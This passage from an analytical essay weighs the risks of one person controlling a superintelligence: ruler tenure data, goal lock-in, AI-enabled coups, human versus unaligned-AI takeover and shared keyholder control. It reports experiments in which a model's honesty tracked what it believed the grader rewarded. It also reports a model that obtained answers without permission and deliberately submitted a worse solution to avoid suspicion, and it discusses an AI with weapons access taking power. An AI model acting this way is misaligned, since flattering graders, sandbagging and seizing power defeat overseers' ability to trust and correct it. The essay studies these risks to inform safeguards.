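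| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

More training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend for harmless coding style choices, where the model increasingly followed the grader over users and developers. The gaps changed little with training when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so the model wasn't just becoming more obedient to everyone.

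If the controller's approval replaced the grader, an AI like the late version would say whatever it expected the controller to reward. A controller who asked for honest criticism but rewarded agreement would get agreement. One who consistently rewarded unwelcome truths might get them, since even the late version mostly kept its promise when it believed honesty would be rewarded. But the controller could reward only the answers they knew to be true, and they could check fewer answers as the AI became more capable. Højmark and colleagues describe an Anthropic model that obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution to avoid suspicion.

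These experiments used unfinished models, and a superintelligence might have very different motives. By definition, a controller's superintelligence reliably follows instructions, so it would be candid if the controller told it to be and meant it, and the controller would get bad information only by choice. If the AI only seemed obedient, the person might not be in control at all, which would be a worse problem than flattery.

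### What might offset the harm

The third premise, that nothing would offset these causes, is probably false. Wealth is the most obvious offset. If a superintelligence made the economy 1,000 times larger, a controller who gave away 1% of output would be giving people ten times what the whole world produces today, so even very slight kindness would be enough to make everyone rich. But wealth would not make freedom easier to grant, because allowing opposition means giving up control. A controller might well be generous with goods and still forbid all criticism, much as some oil monarchies do.

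Davidson thinks people are more likely than AI systems to make huge and stupid mistakes, such as mishandling threats, but adds that a human who followed AI advice could do just as well as an AI. A controller who ignored the advice would not get this benefit.

The longer time horizon is another offset, but as the school example shows, it helps the public only if the controller needs productive citizens or cares about them. All these offsets make the controller's own wishes more important. An ordinary dictator's policies depend partly on what allies, taxpayers and foreign powers will accept, but a person who controls a superintelligence could ignore most of them.

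### How far can we extend the curve?

Even if tenure makes a controller worse, the harm might soon stop growing. Nobody can tell from existing data, because very few rulers have lasted even forty years. Melnick and colleagues' estimate for freedom of assembly implies that the score falls by 0.018 × ln(10), or about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, between year 1 and year 10. The table extrapolates from this first decade in different ways, for a country that starts at the maximum score of 1.

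| Assumption about later years | Fall by year 10 | By year 20 | By year 100 | By year 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effect levels off as the ruler finds trusted supporters | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Each doubling of tenure has the same effect | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Each year has the same effect | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 1 (no freedom left after about 220 years) |

The top row follows the earlier example of a leader who identifies one in five of the untrustworthy supporters each year. In year 20, the top and middle rows differ by less than 0.01, far too little for any study to detect. By year 1,000, the fall in the middle row is more than twice as large as in the top row, and the bottom row has had no freedom of assembly for almost eight centuries. A forecast for year 1,000 therefore depends almost entirely on which curve the forecaster assumes.

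None of the rows accounts for the controller having no coalition. Melnick and colleagues estimate that a large reduction in coalition size lowers freedom of assembly by about 0.25, twice as much as a thousand years of tenure does in the middle row. Their data also don't cover rulers with no coalition at all, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

Most of the mechanisms behind a decline also have a limit. Rulers run out of untrustworthy supporters to replace, and the rulers in Larcom and colleagues' model settle into a mild or harsh routine within a few years. Outdated ideas are an exception because a ruler who never revises them falls further behind as the world changes.

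Time could also do harm without any gradual decline. Suppose a controller has a 1% chance each year of a scare, such as an assassination attempt, that makes them permanently harsh. The chance that this has happened is 10% after ten years, 63% after a century and over 99% after five centuries. But if a harsh controller had a 5% chance each year of becoming mild again, they would be harsh only about a sixth of the time in the long run.

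Human rulers sometimes recover. Kenneth Kaunda and Jerry Rawlings both became less repressive, but they did so under pressure from opponents, donors or a failing economy. A controller might never feel such pressure, so recovery would depend on the controller choosing to change.

### Making control permanent

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve a set of goals for millions of years or more, and to build institutions that competently pursue them. Human institutions drift because each generation interprets the founders' wishes differently, but an AI's goals exist as digital information, which people can copy exactly and check for errors.

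If a file has a 1% chance of corruption each year, a single copy will probably not survive a century intact. But if there are eleven copies, and the system compares them every year and restores the majority version, the file is lost only if at least six copies are corrupted in the same year. The chance of that in any given year is about one in two billion, provided that the failures are independent.

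Controllers who feared that power would change them could have the AI follow the goals they held in their first year and ignore any later orders that conflicted with them. Long tenure could then do no further harm, because the controllers would no longer be making the decisions. But any mistakes in the original goals would become permanent. A controller could also lock in goals during a fit of rage, and the AI would keep following them permanently, even after the rage had passed.

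*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), examines how someone might gain such power. Seizing a country has always required many people's cooperation, but AI systems that can replace soldiers and officials would remove this requirement. Davidson and his co-authors are especially concerned about AI systems that are loyal to one leader, secret loyalties built in during development, and a small group having sole access to the most capable systems. A person who took power this way would skip the long struggle with allies that Svolik describes.

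### A human controller or an unaligned AI?

Some people fear a takeover by an unaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want, and would rather have a human in charge, even a single unelected one. In his Forethought essay, Davidson leans toward thinking the human would be worse.

Davidson starts from the premise that AI developers can reward kindness and honesty far more consistently than evolution, which often rewarded selfishness and cruelty. An average AI should therefore behave better than an average person. But the comparison that matters is between the AIs and the people who would seize power, and most of either would not. If an AI seized power, its training to be obedient must have failed, and its training to have good values may have failed too. A person who seized power would probably be unusually narcissistic, manipulative and callous. People can also be sadistic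 or vengeful, which Davidson considers less likely in an AI.

Davidson also gives reasons for doubt. Developers increasingly train AI on automated tasks such as coding, which reward getting things done rather than kindness. An AI with the resulting drives might use the future for something almost worthless to humans. Højmark and colleagues' results are another reason for doubt, because they suggest that a model's good behaviour may depend on who it thinks is grading it, and an AI that had taken over the world would have no grader. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the Forethought essay recalls that several people had earlier considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

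The research on rulers somewhat weakens the case for a human controller. The first decade of a thousand-year reign is only 1% of the total, so how decently the controller behaves at first matters far less than how they behave after centuries without opposition. The closest cases, such as Stalin and Mao, are not encouraging. The research also makes our familiarity with human behavior less reassuring, because that familiarity comes from people whom others could stop.

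The research on long-serving rulers covers only one side of the comparison between a human controller and an unaligned AI, since nobody has observed an AI ruler. It also shows that some rulers became milder and that the effects of tenure were mostly small. Suppose we score futures from 0 (nothing of value) to 100 (excellent). If someone expects a human controller to achieve 50 and an unaligned AI 10, subtracting 12 points for the effects of long rule still leaves the human ahead, 38 to 10. Someone who expects 20 and 10 should change their mind, because the same subtraction leaves the human at 8. So evidence about tenure should change the choice only for people who already thought it was close.

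The scale leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. An indifferent AI might kill everyone, but it would have no reason to keep people alive to hurt them. A vengeful human might do so, and an unageing one could continue for centuries. Anyone who gives this possibility much weight has more reason to fear a human controller, but this added reason depends much more on the character of the people who seize power than on what long rule does to them.

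Backing a human controller may not prevent an AI takeover. Someone who uses AI to seize a country has to trust it with weapons and can't let many people supervise it. If the AI had goals of its own, this would give it an excellent chance to take power for itself.

### What shared or rotating control would require

If the main danger is one person's unchecked power, the obvious remedy is to have several people share control. Suppose seven people hold keys to a superintelligence, and each has a 20% chance of being willing to abuse it. If any one of them could command it alone, there would be a 79% chance that at least one would abuse it. If it obeyed only when four of the seven agreed, the chance that enough of them were willing would be about 3%.

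This calculation assumes that the keyholders decide independently, but friends or colleagues tend to influence one another. It also leaves out the possibility that one ambitious keyholder could gradually gain influence over the others, as Svolik's dictators do with their allies, and eventually control four keys in effect. An AI that told all seven keyholders about every such step would make this harder.

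Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now has a form of shared control without a fixed term. It filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. A holding company that belongs to the seven co-founders owns it. The share pays no dividends and new stock can't dilute it, so the founders could give away nearly all of their ordinary shares and keep control. It disappears only after the number of founders in the holding company has stayed below three for 90 days.

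The founders lack a controller's freedom because their company has to obey the law and they have to agree among themselves. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, the special share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board through its own share, which never expires. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), written before the public offering, reports that the trustees serve one-year terms but elect their own successors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

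The founders' control ends when enough of them leave, rather than on a set date. If each had a 3% chance of leaving or dying in any year, their control would last about 36 years on average. If they stopped ageing and the chance fell to 0.5%, it would last nearly 220 years. Rules that rely on death or retirement to end someone's power would need rewriting if people stopped ageing.

If AI had replaced the generals and judges who might enforce a fixed term, the superintelligence would have to stop obeying the outgoing controller on the agreed date. Something must also prevent the controller from changing that instruction beforehand, such as a requirement that several other people consent. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend similar safeguards against coups. They want developers to build AI systems that refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and to have outsiders check those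 systems for secret loyalties.

Rotation would also revive Hamilton's worry about leaders who know they must leave office. A president in a final term might steal some money, but a controller in a final year could try to abolish the term limit, change the world in ways no successor could undo, or build a second superintelligence that obeys only them. Shorter terms would create more of these final years. Restricting what any controller can order would therefore be safer than relying on a term limit alone.

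Controllers would also need to be safe after they left. Mugabe's generals reportedly kept him in office because they feared prison, and a former controller would be at the mercy of someone with far more power than any court. The successor could promise to leave them alone, but nobody could enforce that promise unless the superintelligence would refuse an order to break it.
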